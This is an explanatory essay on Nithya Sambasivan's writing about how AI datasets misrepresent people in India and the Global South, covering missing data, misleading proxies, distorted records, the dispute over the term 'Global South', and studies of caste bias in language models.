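# Nithya Sambasivan's "Seeing Like a Dataset from the Global South" and Related Essays

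## The essays and the idea of seeing like a dataset

"Seeing Like a Dataset from the Global South" is a short essay that the researcher Nithya Sambasivan published in 2021 in *Interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It is one of a group of essays on what happens when technology, particularly AI, reaches people in the Global South, a contested name for the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. A dataset here is a structured collection of records that developers use to train or test an AI model. Sambasivan repeatedly argues that datasets poorly represent many of the people the models will be used to judge, and that adding more records often does not fix this.

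Sambasivan studied engineering, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Her graduate work took her to sex workers, slum communities, small traders and street vendors in India, as she recounts in a Google interview, *What drives Nithya Sambasivan’s fight for fairness*. She later founded the human-computer interaction group at Google Research India, in Bangalore, and set up a similar team in Accra. She had left Google by February 2022; Georgia Tech's *GVU Center Brown Bag*, the notice for a talk she gave that month, lists her as a former staff research scientist. At *Interactions* she edited "The Next Billion", a forum on design for communities marginalized by economics, social status, infrastructure or policy. Its name is an industry phrase for people about to come online for the first time,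 mostly in poorer countries.

### The essays in order

The author index *Nithya Sambasivan* lists eight pieces by her in the magazine between 2009 and 2022. Four matter most for the argument about AI and data.

The earliest of the four, *Toward responsible AI for the next billion users* (2018), written with Jess Holbrook, sets out an agenda more than it makes an argument. The author index dates it 2019, and Google's research site lists the same four pages under another title, *Towards Equitable AI for the Next Billion Users* (2019). Holbrook and Sambasivan write as social scientists who work alongside AI researchers, and they offer "research provocations" about beliefs and biases that the field may come to treat as normal. They wanted to raise these while AI was still immature and poorly understood, so that the answers could shape it as it grew more powerful.

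*The Remarkable Illusions of Technology for Social Good* (Sambasivan, 2019), a more pointed piece in the May–June 2019 issue, argues that projects meant to do good can look successful on the surface while doing damage underneath. Problems such as corruption or poor healthcare have decades of history, politics and economics behind them, so a tool tends to relieve a few symptoms without addressing the causes. The scale of newer projects hides this failure. In the early 2000s, projects in poor countries depended on shared telecentres and improvised networks. By 2019 over half the world was online, and a company or ministry could push an app to vast numbers of people without going through any local organisation. Projects also took on the habits of consumer software, such as measuring success by daily and monthly active users. These counts don't show whether the people who opened the app are better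 off, or who could not open it at all.

The essay closes with questions for a design team. Sambasivan first asks whether the project needs technology at all. She then asks which problems most need tackling, whether technology is relevant to them, and who decides. Other questions cover how the technology challenges existing norms and structures, whose interests it serves, who gets left behind, and how the team would know. The rest concern the long-term effects the team expects, what it will do about harms it did not foresee, and how it should measure impact. These are good questions, but a team could answer them all badly and carry on, since the essay attaches no consequence to any answer. The question of how a team would know who gets left behind leads to the later work, because most teams will look for the answer in data.

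"Seeing Like a Dataset from the Global South" followed in 2021. No open copy of its text turned up, so this account of Sambasivan's position on datasets relies on her interview, her talk and her research papers from the same years. In the interview, she says her research in India found that data often cannot represent people or events to begin with, for reasons that include money and access to devices. This challenges the common assumption that developers can fix a biased model by adding data from more groups. Records may come mostly from middle-class men, who are more likely to be online, and a model built on those records will work well for them. She said that over half of India's population lacked internet access at the time, chiefly women and rural and tribal communities. After release, the model may make far more errors about the people missing from its data, or it may make a particular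 error that seriously harms someone, such as naming an innocent person as a suspect or refusing a loan that the applicant should have had. Caste, a hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia, can add biases of its own. Much of this draws on *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), a study of how far Western ideas of fair AI hold in India.

"All Equation, No Human: The Myopia of AI Models" came out in 2022. Judging by the Georgia Tech talk that February on "the myopia of model centrism", it seems to argue that developers prize the model and neglect the data and human expertise it depends on.

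### From a state's register to a training dataset

The 2021 title resembles that of *Seeing Like a State*, a well-known 1998 book by the political scientist James C. Scott. Whether or not Sambasivan took it from there, Scott's main concept, legibility, helps explain what it could mean to see people as a dataset does. Scott uses the term for what officials achieve when they take local customs too complicated for an outsider to follow, such as naming or landholding, and impose a standard grid that a central office can record and monitor.

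Surnames are one of Scott's examples. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had only a given name, and neighbours added a trade, a place or a father's name when they needed to tell two people apart. This worked well within a village but badly for a tax official from elsewhere. In 1427 the Florentine state set out to record its inhabitants' names, wealth, residences, landholdings and ages. The records had a column for surnames, and Scott's summary of his argument, Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), reports that a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. The project failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate. Surnames still spread as the administration expanded, though many people in the poorest and remotest parts of Tuscany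 acquired one only in the seventeenth century.

Scott does not treat legibility as evil in itself. A government needs records of its population whether it wants to deliver disability benefits or watch its enemies. In a reply to Scott on the same site, Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect places it cannot see. This complicates any complaint about people missing from data, since they may lose services but also escape surveillance.

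Scott also extended the idea to business. In the Cato Unbound essay, he wrote that large-scale capitalism simplifies as much as the state does, except that for capitalists the simplification must be profitable. Other writers applied the idea to computing. *High Modernism made our world*, which gathers several such uses of Scott, quotes Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier's argument in "Seeing Like a Data Structure" that computing "supercharges" the kind of abstraction Scott described. Joshi (2020), in *Legibility and Obscurity in the Age of Big Data (I)*, applied legibility to AI and big data, using a case from Susan Erikson's study of the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone. Analysts there mapped the disease with mobile phone call records, treating data from a phone as a proxy for an infected person. In Joshi's account, this led to mistaken assumptions about how the epidemic spread and to policy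 advice that did not match people's lives.

The analogy is a good one, but a training dataset differs from a tax register in important ways. A clerk uses a register to look up the people in it, while a developer uses a dataset to fit a model, which then sorts other people by the patterns found in that dataset. The Tuscans knew about the register and could resist it, but people whose phone records end up in a dataset usually don't know it. The Florentine officials also chose their own questions, whereas developers often reuse records that someone else made for another purpose and inherit choices that nobody on the new project has examined.

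Those choices begin with what to record. In *Every dataset has a perspective*, a short illustrated pamphlet from the DAIR Institute, Wee and Baker (2025) write that turning something into data means deciding what is important enough to record, measure or describe. The next choice is which categories to offer. In a corporate parallel to the Florentine column, Facebook rejected the names of some Indigenous users under its "real name" policy because they did not fit the Anglo-Western pattern that the company took for granted.

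Labels also bring in assumptions. In the most common training method, each record comes with an answer that somebody has marked as correct, and the developer adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) points to evidence that image queries for a word such as "wedding" return very different pictures in different languages. If the people labelling photographs recognise only one kind of wedding, the model learns to label other kinds as something else.

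Testing does not reliably expose any of this, because developers usually test a model on records held back from the same collection. Suppose a model is right for 98 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another. If the second group makes up 5 per cent of the test records, the overall score is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 96 per cent. In a district where the two groups are equal in size, the same model is right 79 per cent of the time. If the test records leave out the second group altogether, the score rises to 98 per cent.

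### Three faults in one register

It is useful to distinguish three ways data can fail, though Sambasivan doesn't classify such failures in her interview or her talk. A rural clinic's patient register is enough to show the differences.

Missing data are people, events or attributes that a dataset ought to cover but does not record, such as a woman who never appears in a clinic's register, perhaps because the clinic is a day's travel away. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for one that nobody measured or could measure. A health ministry uses a proxy when it adds up clinic visits and reads the total as the health of the district. Even if every visit is real and correctly entered, the total can rise because people are sicker or because a new road has opened. Distorted data are records that exist but misstate what happened because of who made them, how they were made, or the pressure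 involved. For example, a nurse who fills in the register at the end of the week may put Tuesday's visit under Friday.

These problems need very different repairs. A supervisor can catch the wrong date by comparing the register with the pharmacy's stock book. Checking can't make visits a measure of health, so the ministry has to measure something else or claim less. The register contains no trace of the absent woman, so someone has to suspect that she exists and then go and find her. Whether she counts as missing depends on how the register is used. It is complete as a record of patients, since she isn't one, but incomplete when an official uses it to plan for the whole district.

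The faults also compound. If the ministry links the register to a list of households, the woman reappears in the linked data with zero visits, and a model that uses visits as a sign of illness will score her as healthy.

### The dispute over "Global South"

The title of the 2021 essay itself uses a broad category, "Global South". The American activist Carl Oglesby first used the phrase in 1969, in an article against the Vietnam War, and it later spread as a politer substitute for "Third World" and "developing countries". For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics about the term and read what they had published online. Eighteen had used it, only two of them in openly critical ways. The interviewees disagreed on whether it referred to regions, low- and middle-income countries, or places with a colonial past.

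The interviewees had four kinds of complaint about the term "Global South". It lumps together countries with very different power and technology. A South African researcher remarked that China and South Africa are both given the label, though China helps decide what internet infrastructure Africa gets. The term also serves as shorthand for backwardness in AI and its regulation. It suggests people who do not understand the technology, so when police in Brazil make wrongful arrests using facial recognition, Brazil seems to be at fault. And it presents whole regions as a market for products from the United States and other centres of power. Several interviewees used the term anyway because it helps them get published and funded. One Latin American researcher has to present work on her own country as informing the "Global South", while colleagues in the United States do not have to mention that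 their work is about the United States.

Because "Global South" is a vague term, factual claims that use it can conflict. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* reports that under 2 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, come from the Global South, and that the vast majority come from the United States and India. Both statements can be true only if India is outside the Global South, but the definition that Radiya-Dixit and Christin cite from the United Nations trade body includes India.

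Twenty interviews cannot show how many readers share these associations. Radiya-Dixit and Christin recruited people who already worked on global politics, interviewed them only in English, and reached few in government or the private sector. They also did not test whether the term changes what a reader believes. Still, the criticism is awkward for Sambasivan, because a single label for more than 70 countries hides their differences, roughly as a crude category in a dataset hides differences between people. The criticism does not undermine the mechanisms, since the woman is missing from the clinic's register whatever one calls her country, but it does weaken the case for applying the claims broadly. A finding about caste, or about who gets online in India, needs separate support before anyone extends it to Ghana or Brazil.

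The complaint about markets applies more directly to Sambasivan's own work. "The next billion users" describes people by their prospects as customers, and she edited a forum under a version of that name while working for a company that wanted those customers. She seems to have come to see the problem. In the abstract of her Georgia Tech talk, she objects that AI developers enrol people in low-resource communities as labourers or as "untapped DAUs", daily active users a company has yet to win.

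Radiya-Dixit and Christin do not propose a replacement for "Global South" because they expect a newer label, such as "Majority World", to pick up the same stereotypes. They also grant that the term can be useful, for instance for winning funding or pointing to a shared history of colonialism. In a policy brief from the same study, *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), they advise researchers to name the region or community they mean. When researchers compare across borders, they should also say which framework justifies the comparison, such as anti-caste principles or Indigenous justice. The 2021 fairness study meets that standard better than the essay of the same year because its title names India, though the title's "and Beyond" would need evidence from outside India.

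## People missing from the data

Sambasivan's case about missing people comes to roughly this, though the numbering is not hers:

1. Digital records come mostly from people who have devices, internet connections and identity papers.
2. Who has these things depends on gender, class, caste and disability.
3. A model learns the patterns of the people in its records, so it works for them and fails other people more often.

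Good evidence supports the claim about unequal access, at least for India. The claim about records is true of only some kinds of data, and the claim about models needs an extra assumption.

### The 2021 India study

Most of Sambasivan's evidence comes from *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, which she wrote with four colleagues at Google. They interviewed 36 people by video, in English, for an hour each. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists and six worked in law or public policy; most of the others were social scientists. All had spent at least ten years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Twenty-four lived in India, and 25 were men. The team recruited some directly and others through personal contacts. They sorted the transcripts into themes, including missing data. For a discourse analysis, they also read news reports, policy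 documents, community media and earlier research about algorithmic systems in use in India since 2009.

Many interviewees argued that India's mandatory Covid-19 contact-tracing app had left out hundreds of millions of people who could not use it because they lacked internet access. Money also influences what data developers collect. One computer scientist said that AI in India favours "rich people problems like cardiac disease and cancer" over tuberculosis. Women's safety apps mark areas as unsafe using data from their users. Many interviewees worried that these users were middle class and tended to mark slums and the neighbourhoods of Muslims and Dalits, the people whom the caste system ranks lowest. Few residents of these areas contribute data, but police might patrol there more heavily because of the apps.

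Some people keep themselves out of the data. Auto-rickshaw drivers cancelled rides in the app and carried the passengers for cash. Women gave apps confusing signals to protect their privacy. In other cases the data exist, but interviewees said the public had no access to figures on migration, employment, education or imprisonment broken down by social group.

Expert interviews are a sensible way to study a subject with little published evidence, because experienced people know of mechanisms that an outsider would not think to look for. But interviews cannot show how common those mechanisms are. The paper reports what "several" or "many" respondents thought, and the team did not measure any model's error rate. The experts also spoke on behalf of the missing people, so even this study includes a rural woman without a phone only through someone else's description. The team recruited people with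 long careers in social justice, who would probably talk a lot about injustice. It seems best to treat the findings as hypotheses, some of which can be checked against survey data.

### Who leaves a record

App data come from people with devices, but census and survey staff visit homes, and police and employers record people who never signed up. The India paper cites 2015 crime figures in which Dalits and Adivasis (India's indigenous peoples) made up 34 per cent of prisoners awaiting trial but 25 per cent of the population. It also describes cities where Dalit sanitation workers had to carry trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS. A poor family can therefore be absent from credit data and heavily represented in police data. If a model is trained on arrests, its data contain too many records of such families, which is a different problem from the one in Sambasivan's argument.

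Aadhaar, India's national identity system, gives each person who enrols a number tied to fingerprints, other biometrics and basic personal details. Its promoters expected it to improve food rations, bank-account opening, school meals and the handling of death certificates. Citing research by Reetika Khera and others, Sambasivan wrote in *Interactions* (2019) that it had instead shut some low-income, older and disabled people out of services. She attributed this to problems with seeding (linking Aadhaar numbers to other records), connectivity, fingerprint scanning and security.

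Seeding means entering a person's Aadhaar number into each welfare scheme's records, so a typing error can prevent the system from recognising someone who is entitled to benefits. A ration shop with no signal cannot check anyone's identity online. Fingerprints worn smooth by age or manual labour are hard to scan. These causes fit the groups that Sambasivan lists. The essay spends only two sentences on the case and gives no count, so it is better evidence of how people lost services than of how many did.

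The people missing from Aadhaar's data can also include those the state already knew. Someone could have collected rations for years on an old card and disappeared from the data only when officials changed what counted as proof. Choosing not to enrol creates difficulties too. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a woman named Yogita who made that choice. One problem took months of negotiation to settle, and the solution was to type dots where the digits of an Aadhaar number should go.

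### Who is online

Sambasivan's 2021 figure of about half of Indians offline is out of date. According to Business Today (2026), an industry survey of more than 87,000 people put the share who were not active internet users in 2025 at 38 per cent, or about 579 million people. (The survey's users and non-users add up to 1.54 billion, which is above the usual estimates of India's population, so the percentage is probably more reliable than the count.)

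Household figures look much better. An official survey in early 2025 found internet access in 86.3 per cent of Indian homes, as People's Archive of Rural India's *Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) reports. But a home with one smartphone counts as connected even if only the father uses it. NCAER's *Data for Development* (2026), from an economic research council in Delhi, gives figures for individuals as well. It draws on a survey of 47,473 households carried out between 2022 and 2024, when about 72 per cent of households were online. Internet use among people aged 15 to 59 was much lower, particularly for women:

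| Household wealth | Men using the internet | Women using the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 41.0% | 22.1% |
| Richest fifth | 69.2% | 46.5% |
| All | 57.6% | 35.6% |

Women in the richest fifth were only slightly more likely to be online than men in the poorest fifth. NCAER also found significantly lower internet use among Muslim women and women from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories that cover most Dalits and Adivasis. Age also makes a large difference, though Sambasivan discusses it less. Only 9.4 per cent of people over 60 used the internet.

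The caste gap in basic access is smaller. CEDA, a data centre at Ashoka University, analysed the 2025 official survey in *Unplugged and Unseen* and found that 86.4 per cent of rural upper-caste households had internet access, against 78.4 per cent of rural Scheduled Tribe households. "Upper-caste" here is a rough label for everyone outside the official disadvantaged categories. The gap in connection quality is wider. In cities, 20.4 per cent of upper-caste households had fibre, against 7.1 per cent of Scheduled Caste households. This probably affects datasets too, because people on slow connections upload fewer photographs and videos.

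The evidence on disability is broader but less specific to India. The United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) reports that, across 46 countries or areas, internet use was on average 11 percentage points lower among people with disabilities than among other people.

The gender gap in mobile internet use extends beyond India, but its size varies by region. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for mobile operators, estimates that the share of South Asian women using mobile internet rose from 17 per cent in 2017 to 51 per cent in 2025. They were still 25 per cent less likely than men to use it. In Sub-Saharan Africa the share of women rose from 23 to 35 per cent, but population growth outpaced this increase, so the number of women not using mobile internet rose from 211 million to 226 million. In Latin America the gender gap was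 1 per cent. A claim about missing women therefore also applies to much of Africa, but a developer in Brazil should look first at other divisions.

### Why reweighting fails

A model can still be accurate when people are missing from its data. If bones break the same way in people with and without phones, a model that detects broken bones in X-rays may work well for patients who were never in its data. Leaving people out does harm when they differ from the recorded people in ways that matter to the model's task.

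An invented example shows how large the error can be. A welfare office in a town of 1,000 men and 1,000 women wants to know how many of them need food aid. It has records for 800 of the men and 400 of the women. Ten per cent of the men need aid, and the rate is the same for those with and without a record. Among the women, 15 per cent of those with a record need aid, compared with 40 per cent of those without.

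| Group | People | In need |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded men | 800 | 80 |
| Unrecorded men | 200 | 20 |
| Recorded women | 400 | 60 |
| Unrecorded women | 600 | 240 |
| Whole town | 2,000 | 400 |

The true rate is 400 out of 2,000, or 20 per cent. In the office's records it is 140 out of 1,200, or 11.7 per cent.

Women make up half the town but only a third of the records. An analyst who notices this would usually reweight the data, counting each record more or less heavily until the groups have their proper shares. Each recorded man then counts as 1.25 men and each recorded woman as 2.5 women. The new estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 15%, or 12.5 per cent. Reweighting balances the data by sex but closes only a tenth of the gap between the original estimate and the true rate.

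Reweighting scaled the 400 recorded women up to 1,000 but kept their 15 per cent rate of need. It would have given exactly the right answer if the unrecorded women had needed aid at the same rate, but 40 per cent of them did. The remaining error is women's share of the town, times the share of women without records, times the difference in need: 0.5 × 0.6 × (40% − 15%), or 7.5 percentage points. Reweighting works when, within each group, whether someone is recorded is unrelated to what is being estimated. In this town, poverty might both keep a woman out of the records and leave her short of food.

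The office cannot discover the mistake from its own files, because they don't contain the 40 per cent figure. Collecting more records from the same kinds of people would only make the office more confident in the wrong answer. Visiting 60 of the unrecorded women, chosen at random, would help far more. About 24 of them would need aid, and the estimate for the whole town would usually fall between 16 and 24 per cent.

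The India paper warns that statistical extrapolation across such "data voids" may be invalid, and it describes a police system with a similar gap in its data. The makers of a facial recognition service used by police in eight states retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars to make it work better on Indians. But Indian film stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, able-bodied and conventionally attractive. The paper gives no error rates for the retrained model, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown.

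### Whether scale has cured the problem

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) is often cited in this debate. It traced the origins of pictures in ImageNet, a collection that many developers used to train image classifiers. About 45 per cent of the pictures whose origin could be identified came from the United States and 2.1 per cent from India. The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures from their own communities, including some of bridegrooms. A classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to label those bridegrooms as chain mail.

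Shankar and colleagues showed that the imbalance and the errors occurred together. They did not add Indian pictures and retrain the classifier, so they did not test whether one caused the other. Their results are also dated. Developers had trained the classifier on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, a tiny amount by current standards, and a model from 2026 may no longer mistake a groom for armour.

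Larger datasets could include more of the people who were missing from the data, because more people are online and leaving records. The text used to train large language models also includes surveys and news reports about people who are offline, which may let a model answer general questions about them correctly. Serving one particular person is harder, because a model with little information about that person may respond as if they were a typical user.

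Zaman and Garimella (2026) found this kind of fallback in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They analysed the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After filtering out messages in which people stated their age, gender or similar details, they had Llama 3.3, an open model Meta released in December 2024, infer each user's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The model classed half of the women as men and put nobody aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It did fairly well on country overall, but it misplaced roughly a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as American or British. Its written explanations suggest that it treated technical topics as a sign that a user was a man and fluent English as a sign that a user was American.

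Llama 3.3 still assumed a default user despite being trained on a very large body of text. This is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because Llama 3.3 is well behind them and Zaman and Garimella ran a compressed version. Their volunteers were also all online already. Of the 212 Indians who also donated their search and video histories, 174 were men.

A model that can guess who a user is may still answer poorly in Marathi or Hausa. Language affects most people in India, where, by the India paper's figures, only about 10 per cent of the population understands English and 30 languages have more than a million speakers each. Results in English can't show how well a model answers in other languages, so evaluators need to test current models in these languages and have native speakers judge the answers. The tests should include spoken questions, since many of the people missing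 from the data cannot read or write.

### Whether to fill the gaps

Alan Chan and three co-authors argue in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* that collecting data about people missing from datasets can continue a colonial pattern, in which Europeans took labour and raw materials from poorer countries and kept most of the wealth. Dataset builders often take people's images without consent, and as of 2021 no successful large-scale scheme paid people for the continued use of their data. Even pictures from the Global South often reflect an outsider's view. The people who label the data also gain little. Workers at one labelling company, Samasource, earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019.

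Chan and his co-authors grant that $8 may be a living wage in some places, and that wider participation has benefits. They mainly object that inclusion on these terms doesn't change who has power and who profits. That is a good reason to change the terms, but it doesn't show that a woman is better off being left out of a health dataset.

The journalist Karen Hao makes a related case in an interview that the AI Now Institute published ahead of India's 2026 AI summit. Hao objects to calling poor countries "data rich" because the phrase encourages their governments to offer up their people's data in return for a say in decisions. Yet one of her main examples of good practice is a data project by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which built a speech recognition tool to transcribe its archive of recordings in te reo Māori. The broadcaster consulted the community throughout and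 refused to give the data to large technology companies. Hao does not seem to object to recording an under-recorded language, provided its speakers stay in control.

People whom nobody counts find it hard to press a claim. *Missing Data*, a 2024 essay by Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio for the research institute Data & Society, describes the people whom Argentina's military government detained and made disappear. In 1980 campaigners demanded a list of names in a petition with more than 12,000 signatures. After the dictatorship fell, the new government produced a list of 8,961, building on about 7,000 names that a group in Brazil had already gathered. Campaigners put the true number at 30,000, but even the incomplete list helped start a process of justice for the families. In Brazil, journalists and a public-security organisation use an information-access law to obtain figures on police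 killings. For 2021, 11 of the 26 states did not provide complete data on the victims' race. In the available data, 81.5 per cent of the victims were Black.

Jungs de Almeida and her co-authors use the term "paradox of exposure" for the trade-off between getting help and escaping surveillance, and they do not conclude that more data are always better. Annita Lucchesi's organisation keeps a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people. Each time the federal government asked for access, the organisation consulted the families, who all said no.

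Who wants the record matters a great deal. In Argentina, the relatives wanted it and used it against the state. A company that gathers faces to improve a product usually does so without the people pictured asking for it, so the Argentine case does little to justify the company's collection. Likewise, Chan's objection has little force against a survey that rural women have asked for to get a clinic.

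Developers need to know people's caste to check whether a model treats Dalits worse, but others could misuse a list of who belongs to which caste. Zaman and Garimella asked their 212 Indian volunteers for their caste category but withheld it from every inference test, because they feared that automated caste classification would help legitimize caste profiling. This fear is reasonable, but the decision means that users do not learn whether their chats reveal their caste, and an advertiser could still run the same test in private. The study did test whether a model could infer religion and voting preference, which can also be dangerous to reveal in India, so it is hard to see why it excluded caste.

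Developers can avoid part of the dilemma by asking people their caste instead of building a model to predict it. CEDA could measure the caste gap in internet access only because official surveys classify households by broad caste category. Similarly, a developer could ask volunteers their caste and then compare a model's error rates across groups. The developer would still have to protect the volunteers' answers, and the official categories may be too broad to reveal bias against a particular caste.

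## Misleading proxies and distorted records

A model can be wrong about someone even when the dataset includes them. A developer may treat an accurate record of one thing, such as phone use, as a sign of another, such as income, or the record itself may be wrong.

### When a proxy works

A proxy works when people with the same recorded value have, on average, the same true value, whichever group they belong to. Proxies that work in one place often fail in another. A computer scientist quoted in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* remarked that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, while in a village its owner is the richest person in town. A model that learned from village data to treat motorbikes as a sign of wealth would overestimate the wealth of many motorbike owners in Mumbai.

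Usage figures can mislead in the same way. In her 2019 essay in *Interactions*, Sambasivan cites Preeti Mudliar's research on public WiFi hotspots in Rajasthan. Mostly men used them, because men could move about more freely than women. Heavy traffic alone might make the hotspots look successful, but it could double without any more women getting online. Counting men and women separately would reveal the problem, but routers don't record users' sex, so someone would have to observe who uses the hotspots.

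In an invented example, Lakshmi and Rekha each earn 9,000 rupees a month and apply for a loan. The lender's existing customers, nearly all of whom own phones, spend about 2 per cent of their income on top-ups (prepaid phone credit), so the lender estimates an applicant's income by multiplying her monthly top-ups by 50. It lends to anyone whose estimated income is above 6,000 rupees. Lakshmi owns a phone and spends 180 rupees, so the lender correctly puts her income at 9,000. Rekha has only a SIM card, which she puts into her husband's phone in the evenings. She spends 60 rupees, so the lender puts her income at 3,000 and refuses the loan.

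Every record in this example is accurate, and a longer history would only confirm Rekha's 60 rupees. The right multiplier for her is 150. The lender could learn this from other women who share phones, but only if it knew who they were and what they earned. It also couldn't use 150 for all women, because that would put Lakshmi's income at 27,000.

According to the India study, popular lending apps there treated calling one's parents daily, storing more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games as signs of good credit. Many interviewees thought the developers had imagined the borrower as a middle-class man, although microfinance research finds that women have high repayment rates. Some women got around the models by borrowing and repaying in male relatives' names, which presumably improved the men's credit histories rather than their own.

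For *Inheriting Discrimination*, Meena, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2022) interviewed people affected by such systems. They reached 32 people by phone in Bangalore and Madurai, of whom 14 worked in sanitation, 11 did domestic work and 7 were community leaders. Most people in these jobs belong to the Scheduled Castes. Several said lenders' software rejected everyone from areas with high default rates. In another case, a whole borrowing group was blacklisted although every member had paid her share.

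Employers used hours on site as a proxy for performance. The sanitation workers objected that cleaning drains for eight hours was dangerous and that they gained nothing by finishing early. Almost all the interviewees wanted employers to judge the quality of the work instead. That would measure performance more directly, but it would also give more discretion to supervisors, who usually come from higher castes. Supervisors already had some discretion over how hours were recorded. One shut down the fingerprint machine at 6:31 for a shift that began at 6:30, and marked anyone who came later as absent. Others sometimes allowed ten minutes' grace, depending on their mood.

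### How other data reveal caste

Developers sometimes delete sensitive information such as caste so that a model can't use it, but this often fails because other data reveal it. The India study lists surname, skin tone, occupation, neighbourhood and language as proxies for caste, and name, neighbourhood, spending, work, language and clothing as proxies for religion. For example, a surname such as Banerjee or Khan, a job in butchery or manual scavenging (clearing human waste by hand), or spending on beef or pork can indicate a person's caste or religion.

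Clues to a person's social group may be less reliable in India than in the United States. American postcodes often reveal race because of past segregation, while many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Skin tone is also less closely tied to caste than to race. Names can be ambiguous too. Sameer, for example, suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. Unreliable clues make it hard for an auditor to measure bias, but they don't protect people much. A lender that turns down applicants with typically Dalit surnames will harm many Dalits even if it misclassifies some of them.

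### Caste bias in language models

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) give the name Sameer as an example in *ImplicitBBQ*, but they tested 11 language models with clues other than names. They wrote short stories about a "Person A" and a "Person B" that hinted at each person's group. For example, one might wear a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins, the highest group in the caste hierarchy. The model had to answer a question about the two people, such as which one was the criminal. The ambiguous stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer was "unknown".

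The bias score for these stories runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no overall lean towards the stereotype. The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.6 for caste. A model would get that score if it named somebody in 80 per cent of the stories and followed the stereotype in seven-eighths of those answers ((2 × 0.875 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.6). The averages were lower for economic status (0.43), age (0.30), region (0.15) and religion (0.11). When the story contained the answer, the caste scores fell to 0.14 or less, so the models relied on caste mainly when the story left the answer out.

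Vedula and colleagues then told the models to be fair and showed them five worked examples. This cut the open-weight models' average score across all traits from 0.31 to 0.06, but their caste score stayed at 0.23. Without this help, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small commercial models, scored 0.23 and 0.15 on caste. The exact caste figures are uncertain because they depend on a short list of clues that only ten people in India had checked.

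*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on financial advice. Its 39,150 prompts, in English and in a mix of Hindi and English, came from imaginary Indian technology workers who asked what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make or what to charge a client. The researchers kept each worker's qualifications fixed and changed one stated identity at a time, drawn from a list of 87 that included 24 for caste. The answers differed by 20.2 per cent on average, roughly the gap between 900,000 and 1.1 million rupees.

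That average also covers religion, region, gender, disability and urban or rural location, so it does not measure caste bias alone. Nor does it record the direction of differences, so it would rise whether a model consistently gave Dalits lower figures or gave erratic answers whenever the wording changed.

Two other studies do report the direction of the bias. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, both now old models, favoured Brahmins and other dominant castes. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of matchmaking by language models, varied candidates' caste and income. The models rated matches within a caste higher, and their ratings fell as the distance between the two castes grew. Many families do want a match within their caste, so these ratings could be defended as accurate predictions of preferences, but only if the user asked for a prediction. A model that marks down a Dalit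 candidate when asked for its own assessment is applying the caste hierarchy itself.

None of these four studies tested a working loan or hiring system, so they don't show how many people have lost money or jobs. But they give good reason to test such systems for caste bias before using them.

### Records made under pressure

Shared phones can also make the records wrong. If Rekha had no SIM card and topped up her husband's number, her 60 rupees would count as his spending, and the lender would overestimate his income by 3,000 rupees. The India study reports that apps often use a phone number to identify a person, even though women borrow phones and many people have several SIM cards or change numbers often. In door-to-door surveys, the head of the household, usually a man, often answers for the women, and the interviewer records his answers as the women's own. The dataset then contains the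 right number of women, so a check for missing women would not detect the error.

Payment records can be similarly misleading. An Indian employment scheme guarantees each household 100 days of manual work, such as building roads, and pays the wages electronically. Its promoters promised direct, instant and transparent payments. Sambasivan's 2019 essay cites a study by Srinivasan and others, which found that the money passed through layers of middlemen and arrived 43.6 days late on average, and that villagers had to bribe contractors. The essay doesn't describe the payment database, but a cash bribe is unlikely to appear in one. If the bribes are missing, a model that estimated villagers' incomes from the official payments would be least accurate for those who paid the most in bribes.

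In *When is Machine Learning Data Good?* (2022), Thakkar, Ismail and colleagues, including Sambasivan, followed Indian public health data from village visits to AI models. They interviewed 23 frontline health workers, 10 developers, and 13 data stewards, who enter and check the records.

The health workers are paid for completed tasks, and their registers are the evidence that they did the work. Senior officers also make surprise visits to check the registers, mostly to see whether the work is getting done. Workers therefore have good reason to make their registers look complete, and they give more attention to better-paid tasks, which affects what they record. For Covid-19 surveys, they earned about $14 a month for visiting a hundred houses a day. The data stewards reported missing entries and fudged data, and the developers found swapped heights and weights and suspicious clusters of near-perfect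 values. One developer called the predictions of high-risk pregnancies "totally off".

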